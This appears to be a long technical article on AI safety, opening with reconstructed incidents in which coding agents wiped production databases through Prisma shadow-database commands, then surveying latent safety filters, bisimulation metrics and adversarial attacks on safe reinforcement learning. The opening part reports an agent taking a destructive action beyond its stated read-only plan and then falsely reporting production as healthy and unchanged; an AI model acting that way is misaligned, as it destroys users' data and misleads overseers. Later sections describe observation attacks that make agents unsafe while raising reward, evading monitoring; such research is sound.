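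Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published in July, reconstructs how an agent erased the company's own production database with Prisma, a program for managing the structure of databases. The agent wanted to compare the database with its recorded structure, which requires a "shadow database", a scratch copy in which Prisma replays earlier changes. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, as Madden (2026) explains on behalf of Prisma's makers in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. The agent's command used a variable named PROD for both the database to inspect and the shadow database, so Prisma wiped the production database. The command would have been harmless if it had given the address of an empty scratch database as the shadow database.

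In the session transcript that Wisp found, the agent noted just before the command that it would carry out only read-only checks, and reported just after it that production was healthy and unchanged. At that point the database was empty, and 72 seconds after the command a returning user got a new account. The agent had evidently identified the environment as production but was wrong about what the command would do, so a clearer label on the database would not have corrected the mistake.

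Wisp also advises against asking an agent afterwards why it did something, because the agent will produce a plausible story. The transcript is better evidence. By that standard, the evidence that the PocketOS agent confused two environments is weaker, since it is mostly the agent's own later explanation.

The same uncertainty affects an accident that AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates to July 28. A developer had given Claude Opus 5 access to the production database of a personal website, and the agent ran the same Prisma comparison with the production address as the shadow database. Antipov's Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) adds that Prisma reset all 22 tables, including users and reviews, and that backups saved only part of the data. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest.

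Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. That may be right, but the agent at Wisp ran the same kind of command knowing that the database was production. The address was on the screen in both cases. The agent could have looked up the effect of the shadow option, since Prisma's documentation warns users not to give the same address for both databases.

In each of these four cases, a more careful agent could have found the decisive fact and avoided the accident. The opaque bottle is different, because a camera cannot see its contents. We can't tell from these accidents how often agents make such mistakes, because people rarely write posts about deletions that go as planned.

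Madden prefers to solve this by changing the tool. Prisma 8, the new version, has no shadow database and no command that resets a database. It also stores a marker in every database recording the version of its structure, and it refuses to apply a change if the marker does not match the change's starting version. Madden mentions an accident in which an agent dropped 87 tables because a settings file pointed at production and the tool did not check. The marker would stop a change that reached a database with the wrong version, but companies often keep a test database at the same version as production so that their tests are realistic. Because the marker records only the version, it is then identical in both databases, and the check cannot tell them apart.

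## Information that a learned representation discards

A version marker sums up a whole database in one value and leaves out whether the database is production. A learned encoder can also lose a decisive fact, even when the camera shows it clearly. Unlike the designers of a version marker, the people who train an encoder usually don't choose what it keeps, because that depends on what the training rewards.

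### What training rewards

Many encoders learn by reconstruction, in which a second network rebuilds the image from the latent and training reduces the squared error summed over all pixel values. Suppose the latent has room for only one of the two changes from the earlier raw-image example, the line of acid or the brighter lamp. Leaving out the acid, which changes 60 values by 0.1, adds 60 × 0.1² = 0.6 to the error. Leaving out the brighter lamp, which changes all 12,288 values by 0.01, adds 12,288 × 0.01² ≈ 1.23. If both facts vary equally often, training favours an encoder that records the lamp and drops the acid.

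Other encoders are trained with a second network that predicts the latent of the next image from the current latent and the action. This would be trivial if every image had the same latent, so the training loss also includes a term that keeps the latents spread out. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that this combination can still lose information a controller needs. In their proof, part of the state is stable and shrinks by itself, while the rest is unstable and grows unless the controller corrects it. If an encoder keeps only the stable part, its next latent can be predicted without error and its latents can still be spread out as required. The training loss therefore stays at its minimum even if the encoder discards an unstable quantity that starts at 0.001, doubles at every step and passes 1 after ten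 steps. No controller that uses only this latent can stabilise the system.

The proof shows that a bad encoder can reach the minimum, not that training always produces one. Toso and colleagues also trained encoders this way on a small artificial system and on a simplified model of a pole balanced on a cart. Both encoders represented the unstable direction badly, and the controllers that used them failed.

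Their remedy is an extra training task called inverse dynamics, in which a network must infer the robot's actions during a short sequence from the sequence's first and last latents. For linear systems, they prove that if the network can infer the actions perfectly, the encoder has kept every direction of the state that actions can reach within the length of the sequence. This guarantee covers the angle of the pole, which the cart's movements affect, but not a fact that no action changes, such as the position of a fixed obstacle.

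### Why a filter cannot restore what the encoder dropped

Let Φ(s) = E(g(s)) be the latent that state s produces. A latent safety filter receives this latent and a proposed action, and either accepts or refuses the action. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues prove a proposition with two parts:

1. If Φ(s) = Φ(s′), any such filter makes the same decision in s and s′ for every action.
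2. If g(s) = g(s′), then Φ(s) = Φ(s′).

A filter that receives only the latent Φ(s) must treat an action the same way in any two states that share a latent. If the action is safe in s and a hazard in s′, every such filter is wrong in at least one of them. An encoder maps identical observations to the same latent, so a second encoder that reads the image can distinguish the two states only if their observations differ.

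Remembering earlier latents may not help either. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues construct a system with a hidden quantity that grows by itself and never affects the latent. Suppose this quantity is multiplied by e every second, and the system becomes unsafe when the quantity passes 1. A run that starts at 0 stays safe forever, while a run that starts at 0.01 becomes unsafe after ln 100, or about 4.6, seconds. Both runs have the same latents and actions at every moment, so a monitor that reads only that history can't distinguish them.

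Training another network on top of the latent also cannot recover a difference that the latent lacks, though it can amplify a faint one. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let a user specify a failure by supplying an image of it, and their filter then keeps the robot's latent from becoming too similar to that image's latent. They found that the world model's own latents were often not informative enough for this comparison, so they trained another network to map them to features related to failure.

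### Counting the safe actions that a filter must refuse

A filter that has to avoid hazards will refuse safe actions too if the latent does not separate them. Mootz and colleagues measure how many. Their data consist of transitions, each of which is one action in one situation, labelled safe or hazard according to its outcome. Two transitions almost never have exactly the same latent, since latents are lists of continuous numbers. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents and similar actions into *cells*, and define the *overlap* as

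overlap = safe transitions in cells that also contain a hazard / all safe transitions

If a filter makes one decision per cell, it can reject every recorded hazard only by refusing each cell that contains one, along with all the safe transitions there. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe transitions it can refuse, and a filter that refuses only those cells refuses exactly that share.

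Suppose there are four cells with 100 safe transitions and 20 hazards:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | Accept |
| B | 30 | 1 | Refuse |
| C | 10 | 9 | Refuse |
| D | 0 | 10 | Refuse |

The overlap is (30 + 10)/100 = 40%, and most of it comes from the single hazard in cell B. If the filter were allowed to miss one hazard in 20, it could accept cell B and reject only 10% of the safe transitions. An encoder that put this hazard in cell D instead would also reduce the overlap to 10%, without missing any hazards.

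The overlap also depends on cell size. It is 100% if all transitions share one cell, and it falls to 0% if each has its own, even when the encoder outputs random numbers. The measure is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but a single value gives little information about one encoder.

### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz and colleagues used this measure in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. In each episode, a block occupies one of seven free squares. Other sensors give the ball's position and velocity, but only the camera images show where the block is. An action consists of five pushes, which the filter can replace with braking. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches the block or a wall during the pushes or the braking that follows.

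The data are 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and 16.8% of the actions were hazards. Mootz and colleagues used 1,600 episodes for training, 400 for choosing settings, 600 for setting the filters' thresholds and 400 for testing. They compared three designs:

- **Planner latent.** A world model of the kind that Toso and colleagues developed, including inverse dynamics, learns without safety labels. A classifier trained on the labels then reads its latent.
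- **Joint latent.** The same world model also has to predict the safety label during its training.
- **Safety latent.** A separate encoder reads the same images and ball data, but learns only to predict the safety label and how long the ball takes to brake.

The planner itself always used the original world model. Conformal calibration set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of hazards.

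To test whether the latents record the block, Mootz and colleagues also made 600 scene pairs. The scenes in each pair share the same ball position, velocity and action, but the block is in a different square, so the action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one. The last row of the table covers 109 test runs in which the block did not cut the ball off from the goal.

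| Result | Planner latent | Joint latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs in one cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

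The scene pairs are the clearest evidence that the planner's encoder discarded information about the block, because the block is the only difference between the two scenes in a pair. With the planner latent, the filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. In a typical pair, the distance between the two planner latents was 0.000012 times the typical distance between hazard scenes from different pairs. With that typical distance as the unit, a score that goes from 0 to 1 within the pair needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 83,000. For the safety latent, the distance within a pair was 0.88, so a constant of 1.1 is enough.

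Toso and colleagues' theorem may explain why the block disappeared from the representation. The ball's pushes never move the block, so recovering the actions does not require knowing where the block is. Adding safety labels to the world model's training changed little, but this was tested in only one training run with one weight on the safety task, and a heavier weight might have preserved more information.

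The share of safe actions refused is harder to interpret, because it also depends on how easily a small classifier can use the information it gets. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same kind of classifier the full state, including the block's position, it refused 25.9% of safe actions. That is more than with the safety latent, even though the full state leaves nothing out. With only the ball's position and velocity, it refused 55.6%, far more than with the planner latent, which also hardly records the block. The encoders differ in other ways too: the safety encoder is a convolutional network with a latent of 20 numbers, while the other two are transformers with latents of 192.

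Doubling the number of latent regions reduced the overlap for all three latents, but the safety latent's overlap was still much lower than the others'. It was 0.37, compared with 0.78–0.81 for the joint latent and 0.84–0.86 for the planner latent.

In the test runs, the planner without a filter also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all 150 runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The safety-latent filter reduced these figures to 6% and 1%. When the filter used the planner latent or the joint latent, the ball rarely hit anything, mainly because the filter kept stopping it. The ball reached neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions in 61% of the 109 runs with the planner latent and 68% with the joint latent.

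Mootz and colleagues note that their results come from one environment and one world model, and that they have not tested the comparison on hardware. The 2% level applies to random actions like those in the data, but a planner may choose unusual ones.

### A distance based on consequences

The planner latent placed scenes with opposite risks almost on top of each other. One could instead train an encoder to put situations close together only if they have similar consequences. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first published in 2004, define a distance of this kind, called a *bisimulation metric*:

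d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ c_R · |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + c_T · K(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ]

R is the reward for the action, and P(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next states. The weights c_R and c_T are positive and add up to at most 1. K is the least effort needed to turn one set of probabilities into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance d it moves. The definition of d is therefore recursive. Ferns and colleagues show that one can compute d by setting all distances to 0 and applying the formula repeatedly until they settle.

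Suppose the robot with the bottle gets a reward of 1 at every step until a catastrophe and 0 forever after, and let c_R be 0.1 and c_T be 0.9. After one tilt, the world is permanently either harmless or catastrophic. The distance x between these two outcomes satisfies x = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × x, so x is 1. The full and the empty bottle give the same immediate reward, but tilting them leads to opposite outcomes, so the distance between them is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Switching on a lamp changes neither rewards nor outcomes, so the distance between lamp on and lamp off is 0. Pixel distance, in contrast, was larger for the lamp than for the acid.

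Risk cannot jump between nearby states under this distance. The catastrophic state is at least c_R away from every other state, because its reward differs by 1. If the probability that an action leads straight to catastrophe differs by D between s and s′, then at least D of the probability has to move at least that far, so K is at least c_R · D. The definition multiplies K by c_T, which gives

|r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| ≤ d(s, s′) / (c_R · c_T)

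This is a Lipschitz condition with L = 1/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 11. It holds by construction because a large difference in risk makes the distance large. Ferns and colleagues prove a similar bound for the total reward an agent can expect in the long run. Plaut and colleagues' mentor algorithm could use such distances to decide when to ask for help.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train an encoder whose latents have these distances. For each pair of recorded situations, they add the difference in reward to the discounted distance between the predicted next latents, and train the encoder to make the distance between the current latents match that sum. To make this practical, they compare situations under the agent's current policy instead of taking the maximum over all actions.

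In a test on a simulated highway with 20 other vehicles, an agent using the method was rewarded for progress and penalized for each collision. It drove 179 m on average, compared with 123 m for an agent that learned directly from pixels and 107 m for one using another method that learns latents. An obstacle on the right produced similar latents whether it was a wall, a car or a truck, while clouds and the sun's position had little effect on the latents. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds an encoder based on the same distance to a predictive world model, to suppress visual details irrelevant to planning.

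However, the distance is defined between states, while an encoder receives observations. Zhang and colleagues treat a few consecutive images as the full state and leave open the question of partial observability. A full and an empty opaque bottle produce the same images, so no encoder can place them 0.9 apart.

### The catastrophe has to be in the data

In the highway test, the agent could learn from collisions because they happened in a simulator. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, show what happens when the data contain no such events. For the version of the distance that follows the agent's policy,

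largest distance between any two states ≤ c_R / (1 − c_T) · largest difference in reward under the policy

If only a catastrophe lowers the reward, and none has occurred, all rewards are equal and the right-hand side is 0, so every state has the same latent. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves the same result for a variant that measures distance by the angle between latents.

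If the reward also depends on progress, the latents do not all merge, but they may encode only what affects progress. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) reports that bisimulation latents mainly capture the features that affect the reward and may miss others that matter for control. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to walk. Its latents will probably also work for running, but not for picking up objects, because objects never affected its reward.

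This distance would help an agent avoid a catastrophe, but the agent can learn it only from examples of that catastrophe or from someone else's knowledge of it.

Computing the distance under the agent's own policy makes the problem worse. An agent that never tilts a bottle gets the same reward from full and empty ones, so the learned distance between them is 0, although the original definition gives 0.9. Training can then remove the information that makes not tilting the right choice, and if the policy later changes, the agent can't tell from the latent which bottles are risky to tilt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, find that the usual distance fails to represent some situations because it defines the difference in reward imprecisely. Their revised distance compares pairs of states and actions, which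 could distinguish tilting a bottle from setting it down, but only if someone supplies the reward for tilting.

A low training error does not rule out these failures. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers two recorded states with equal rewards, where the data do not show what happens after the next step. Training requires only that the distance between the two states equal γ times the distance between their successors, where γ is the discount factor. The data do not determine the distance between the successors, so infinitely many pairs of distances give zero error. In the paper's example, the learned distance is too large, which may only make an agent too cautious, but it can also be too small. If every recording stops when the robot begins to tilt, an encoder can set both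 distances to 0 and merge the full and empty bottles without any training error.

Some methods keep latents from merging without learning anything about hazards. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the observed difference in reward with the difference between two predictions that include random noise. These predictions usually differ even if the true rewards are both 0, so the latents stay apart. This improved exploration in simulated robot and maze tasks. But where no reward has ever appeared, the guaranteed separation comes from the noise, so it is no larger between a full and an empty bottle than between two empty ones. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong add inverse dynamics and a bonus for surprising events, which helped when rewards were rare. They still warn that removing information that seems unrelated to the task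 could lead to unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations.

### Getting examples without the catastrophe

A simulator can supply the missing examples, but only for hazards that someone has built into it. Mootz and colleagues obtained their labels without real collisions, by simulating each action and the braking that followed. Their safety encoder learned to record the block because the simulated maze contained blocks and the labels marked touching one as a hazard.

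*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated hand that learns to turn a pen. With each of two standard algorithms, the hand dropped the pen more than 6,600 times during training. To learn more from each failure, Mani and colleagues label every earlier state with the number of steps that remained until the failure. If an agent fails at step 20, for example, step 17 gets the label 3, whereas an ordinary failure label would mark only step 20. A network learns to predict this number as a set of probabilities, and the agent receives the prediction along with its usual input.

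Agents with this extra input failed less often during training and learned faster. After learning from a robot that pressed buttons, the network also helped a similar robot with a new task, reaching a goal. Failures in a setting where they do little harm can therefore make later learning safer, if the hazards are similar. But the network initially has no information about failures, and Mani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent without prior information will probably violate its safety constraints while exploring.

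Researchers can also replace the catastrophe with a harmless substitute. They can record many spills of rice instead of acid, because rice is easy to clean up. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) trained a filter to stop a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag. People labelled images as safe or failed, and a penalty on steepness turned these labels into a score that changes gradually from safe to failed.

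Nakamura and colleagues prove that, if the dynamics are not too sensitive to the state, the steepness of the filter's long-term safety estimate is at most a fixed multiple of the score's steepness. Halving the score's steepness therefore halves this limit. With a less steep score, the filter could make small corrections to the arm's movements instead of stopping them, and the share of attempts that were both safe and successful rose from 38% with an earlier filter to 80%.

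Nakamura and colleagues assume that the camera shows whether a failure has occurred. Their method also works within the latent representation, so smoothing cannot separate a safe situation from an unsafe one if both have the same representation. Extra sensors during training can help the representation keep more information, as the infrared camera did in the wax test by Kim and colleagues.

Near misses are another source of examples, and they are much more common than accidents. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) cites a large study of everyday driving that recorded hundreds of crashes but thousands of near-crashes, and argues that learning from crashes alone is statistically inefficient. The random error in an estimated frequency is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events, so it is about 6% with 300 events and about 2% with 3,000. The additional events help only if near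 misses have the same causes as crashes.

Near misses also have to be recognisable. A car's cameras can record a child who runs into the road just behind it. But suppose a shelf holds two opaque bottles, one empty and one full of acid. A robot that happens to pick the empty one records an ordinary, successful tilt, and its data contain no sign that it came close to pouring acid on someone's hand.

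## Adversaries who choose what an observation hides

In the storeroom with 1,000 identical bottles, chance decides whether the robot picks the one that holds acid. Someone who wanted an accident could put acid in the bottle it picks, which does not change the image. They could also alter the image slightly and leave the contents alone, or choose which bottles reach the robot and in what order. Each of these powers breaks different guarantees, so protection against one may be useless against another. Researchers also study such adversaries for settings where nobody is attacking, because a guarantee that holds against the worst interference of a given size also covers sensor errors of that size.

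### Choosing the hidden state

Suppose the robot earns 1 for tilting an empty bottle, 0 for setting any bottle down, and −500 for pouring acid on someone's hand. The last two columns show each action's average reward if the bottle is chosen at random from the 1,000, and its reward if an adversary chooses the bottle.

| Action | Empty bottle | Acid bottle | Chance picks | Adversary picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
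| Tilt | 1 | −500 | 0.499 | −500 |
| Set down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tilting is better when chance picks the hidden state, but an adversary who picks it raises tilting's risk from 0.1% to 100%. The average risk over the fiber (the states that share an observation) weights each state by its probability. The adversary sets those probabilities and puts all the weight on the worst state, so the average equals the worst case.

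An adversary with limited access does less damage. If they control one pick in 100 and chance decides the rest, the risk is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 1.1%. That is still about 11 times the original 0.1%. The robot cannot calculate this risk without knowing how often the adversary interferes.

It also matters whether the adversary chooses once or repeatedly. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) treats planning with uncertain probabilities as a game against an opponent called nature, which either fixes the probabilities once or chooses them again at every step. If a supplier fixes the share of acid bottles once, the robot can estimate it by having someone open a sample. If the supplier chooses again for each delivery, the robot can learn nothing about the next bottle from that sample.

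This power is so effective because the state is hidden. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) also lets an adversary influence the next state, but in a decision process where the agent sees the state it ends up in. In that setting, an agent can learn how the adversary's moves affect the world, and the paper's algorithm has guarantees on both reward and safety violations.

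### Altering the observation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define a model for an adversary who changes only what the agent sees. Their *state-adversarial Markov decision process* adds one element to an ordinary decision process: a set B(s) of states that the adversary may make state s look like. Each step then goes as follows:

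1. The world is in state s, and the adversary shows the agent some ν(s) from B(s).
2. The agent chooses an action as if the state were ν(s).
3. The world moves to its next state from s, the true state.

B(s) is usually a ball containing everything within distance ε of s. Without the adversary, the agent would see the state perfectly. An ordinary POMDP does not describe this situation, because its observation probabilities are fixed in advance, while the adversary picks whichever observation harms this particular agent most.

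Such an adversary can erase a small difference between two images. Suppose a line of acid changes some pixel values by 0.1, and the adversary may change any value by up to 0.05. They can add the line at half strength to the image of the empty bottle and fade the line in the image of the full one by half. The two images are then identical, so the total variation distance between them is 0 and the two-state limit applies in full. In general, an adversary with a limit of ε per pixel can hide the difference between any two states whose images differ by at most 2ε in every pixel.

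Zhang and colleagues show that an adversary who alters observations can change which policy is best. In a small example with three states, the policy that is best without an adversary gets no reward once the adversary makes one state look like another. A policy that acts at random is unaffected and still gets some reward. There may also be no optimal policy, because the policy that does best from one state can do worse than another policy from a different state.

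They also prove a limit on how much reward the adversary can take away. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that its constant was slightly too small and corrected it:

loss ≤ 2 · R / (1 − γ)² · D

R is the largest reward in one step, and γ is the discount factor. D measures how far the adversary can shift the agent's action probabilities, in total variation, averaged over the states the agent visits. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, D is multiplied by 20,000. No two policies can differ by more than 200 in total reward, so the limit is informative only if D is below 1%.

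Many training methods therefore penalise policies whose actions change when the observation changes slightly. The penalty makes an agent harder to manipulate, but it also discourages a robot from tilting empty bottles and setting full ones down when only a faint line distinguishes them. A robot that sets every bottle down has D = 0 but gets nothing done.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, reply that the conflict is rare. They prove that if no permitted alteration leads to a state with a different best action, an optimal robust policy exists and is the same as the ordinary optimal policy. They also argue that states where this condition fails make up almost none of the state space in complex tasks. This is reassuring for average reward but less so for catastrophes, because the condition fails when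 two nearly identical images require opposite actions, and an adversary will look for such cases however few there are.

### An attack that raises the reward

A sudden drop in an agent's performance may alert its operators. However, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, found that altered observations can make an agent unsafe while it appears to perform better than before.

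Some agents are designed to maximise reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. A policy is *tempting* if it earns more reward than the best safe policy, so every tempting policy is unsafe. If an adversary alters the observations of an optimal safe agent and the agent's reward goes up, the agent must have broken the safety limit, but someone monitoring only the reward would see an improvement.

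Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. In the "run" tasks, a robot earns reward for moving fast and incurs a cost if it exceeds a speed limit or leaves its lane. In the "circle" tasks, it earns reward for circling but must stay inside a safe area. The adversary could change each observed value by at most 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots. The arrows show the effect of the reward-raising attack on agents with ordinary safety training. The last two columns are for agents that also trained on observations altered in this way, a method called *adversarial training*.

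| Robot and task | Reward | Cost | Reward after adversarial training, no attack | Cost after adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 561 → 625 | 0.2 → 184 | 498 | 0.04 |
| Drone, run | 346 → 359 | 0 → 79 | 226 | 6.6 |
| Ant, run | 703 → 714 | 1.3 → 121 | 596 | 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 447 → 296 | 1.3 → 89 | 275 | 1.7 |
| Drone, circle | 707 → 122 | 4.6 → 20 | 358 | 2.4 |
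| Ant, circle | 187 → 232 | 4.5 → 81 | 123 | 3.0 |

The attack raised the cost in all six tasks, but it was inconspicuous in only four, because the reward fell sharply in the other two. The proof requires that the agent is optimal and that the adversary has enough power to raise the agent's reward, so at least one of these conditions must have failed in those two tasks. An older attack, which tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible, often did little harm to safety, because a robot that performs badly may also stay away from danger.

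Adversarial training greatly lowered the cost under attack, but the agents earned 11% to 49% less reward even when nobody was attacking. The smoothness penalty was less reliable. It reduced the car's cost in the run task from 184 to 12 but left the ant's at about 123.

A bound in the same paper helps explain why smoothness is a poor fit for near-identical observations. If the adversary alters a single observation, then

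extra cost ≤ 2 · L · ε · C · (p + γ/(1 − γ))

C is the largest cost of one step, p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state next, and L limits how steeply the agent's action probabilities change with the observation. If two images are a distance ε apart and require opposite actions, L must be at least 1/ε. If an adversary can move the image by ε, then L · ε is at least 1, and for any γ of 0.5 or more, the bound is no lower than the largest possible cost.

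Liu and colleagues point out that an agent that stays safe under the most harmful alteration stays safe under every other alteration of the same size. Training only approximates the most harmful one, however. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested alterations that build on one another over time. In a task with a rolling ball, agents trained against Liu and colleagues' cost-raising attack had a cost of 29.3 under the new attack, compared with 1.6 for agents trained with the *TCRL* method. Under the older attack, the agents trained against it did better, with a cost of 4.6 compared with 6.6. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that a smoothness penalty reduced the harm from another attack, while adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. The best defence evidently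 depends on the attack, so a good result against known attacks is weak evidence about how an agent will do against new ones.

### Proofs that a decision stays constant

*Certified robustness* avoids this problem by covering all alterations up to a certain size, including those nobody has thought of. A certificate for an input x and a radius r is a proof that the decision is the same for every input within r of x. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that certificates are sound but not complete, so the decision may be constant within r of x even when no certificate is available.

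A Lipschitz condition gives the simplest certificate. Suppose a classifier labels an image safe if its score is above 0.5, and the score satisfies the condition with L = 2. An image with a score of 0.8 is 0.3 above the threshold, so no change smaller than 0.3/2 = 0.15 can reverse the decision. Other methods calculate how far each layer of a network can shift its output, or add random noise to the input many times and use the most common answer.

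For an agent that acts repeatedly, *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds noise to every observation and certifies a minimum total reward, even against an adversary who adapts to the agent. The adversary may still change individual actions, so the certificate rules out a catastrophe only if it would push the reward below that minimum. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), adding noise reduced the success rate to about 65% when there was no attack. The researchers therefore deploy the policy without noise, and the certificate does not cover that policy.

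### When the true answer changes inside the ball

A certificate proves that the decision is constant inside the ball, but not that it is right. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that if the true answer changes inside the ball, the certificate guarantees a wrong decision somewhere in it. Suppose a robot tilts an empty bottle, and a certificate proves that its decision stays the same when each pixel value in the image changes by up to 0.1. The image with the line of acid is within that range, so the robot will tilt the full bottle too.

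Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They chose a classifier proven to label at least 87% of the test images correctly even if every pixel value changes by up to 0.4. They then altered digits within that limit so that people would read a different digit. A program made 100 of these images, and one of the researchers made 50 by hand. They showed the images to 40 people.

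The classifier agreed with the people on 63% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, and the classifier kept the original label for 96% of the program's images, but people no longer read the same digit in many of them. On the program's images where people's reading had changed, a network without any protection agreed with people 51% of the time, while none of the five robust models in the same comparison did so more than 27% of the time.

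*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of *robustness*. "Constant-in-the-ball" robustness requires the decision to stay the same throughout the ball of allowed perturbations, while "exact-in-the-ball" robustness requires it to be correct at every point in the ball. Safety requires correct decisions, but most certificates show only that the decision stays the same.

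If a distance always placed inputs with the same answer closer together than inputs with different answers, one could classify any input by its nearest labelled neighbour. Tramèr and colleagues use this to prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself. A similar difficulty arises when Plaut and colleagues' mentor algorithm requires an embedding in which distances reflect danger.

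A more modest reply is to make the ball smaller than the gap between classes. If safe and dangerous images are always at least 2r apart, any image within r of a safe one is at least r from every dangerous one. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can then be correct and constant within r of every image. In standard image collections, they measured gaps at least three times the usual radius.

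Even when a dataset has a gap between classes, an adversary can make images that fall within it. In MNIST, the closest training images of different digits differ by 0.737 in at least one pixel, which suggests that changing each pixel by up to about 0.37 would not change the digit. But when Tramèr and colleagues' program changed pixel values by at most 0.3, people read a different digit in 21 of the 100 images.

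The right answer for an image of a digit is whatever people read in it, but whether a bottle is safe to tilt depends on its contents. If someone adds a false line of acid to the image of an empty bottle, the bottle is still safe to tilt, so the decision should not change. But a bottle full of acid can produce the same image. A gap is therefore useful only if it separates the images that safe and dangerous states really produce and is more than twice as large as any change the adversary can make.

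By this standard, the opaque bottle has no gap. The bottle with a transparent strip has a gap of 0.1, which allows a radius just under 0.05, as long as no bottle shows a fainter line. If the line can be arbitrarily faint, this gap disappears too. Text leaves even less room for a certificate. "Can I stand behind the railing?" becomes dangerous when one word changes, so if a certificate covers any one-word change, the answer to one of the two questions must be wrong.

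Even with a gap, an agent may be unable to learn the right classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any amount of training data, there are tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%. A region with a better shape than a ball may help in some cases. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) uses selected training examples to define the faces of its certified regions, and can certify some changes too large for standard methods to certify. Such a region could in principle include a much brighter lamp but exclude a line of acid.

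### Choosing which inputs arrive

An adversary may also choose which inputs the agent receives, and when, without changing the world or the images. Suppose a mentor tilts a bottle if a sensor reading is below a threshold between 0 and 1, and the agent has to learn the threshold. An adversary who can choose exact readings always picks the middle of the range where the threshold could still be. Tilting and not tilting are then both consistent with everything the agent has learned, so the agent can be wrong every time.

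One version of Plaut and colleagues' theorem prevents this by requiring inputs to be spread out. The adversary chooses only a probability distribution, and the input is drawn from it at random. The distribution must be *σ-smooth*, meaning that no region's probability exceeds 1/σ times its share of the input space. After 20 halvings, the range that could contain the threshold is about a millionth of the original. With σ = 0.1, the next reading has at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling inside it. This holds even if the adversary knows the agent's algorithm and everything that has happened so far, as *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) allows.

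The condition is much more demanding than it looks when observations are raw images. Suppose a robot works in a dim room where all 12,288 values of its camera image stay below 0.5. Such images fill only 2^(−12,288) of the space of possible images, so σ can be no larger than that. This version of Plaut and colleagues' regret bound grows with 1/σ, so it is useless here.

One can instead measure spread relative to another distribution, such as that of the images a camera normally records, though the learner may not know that distribution. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) reports that not knowing it makes essentially no difference to the results for classification. But Liu and Roy (2026) prove in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* that it makes learning harder in a related problem, where the learner predicts probabilities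 and is penalized heavily for confident mistakes.

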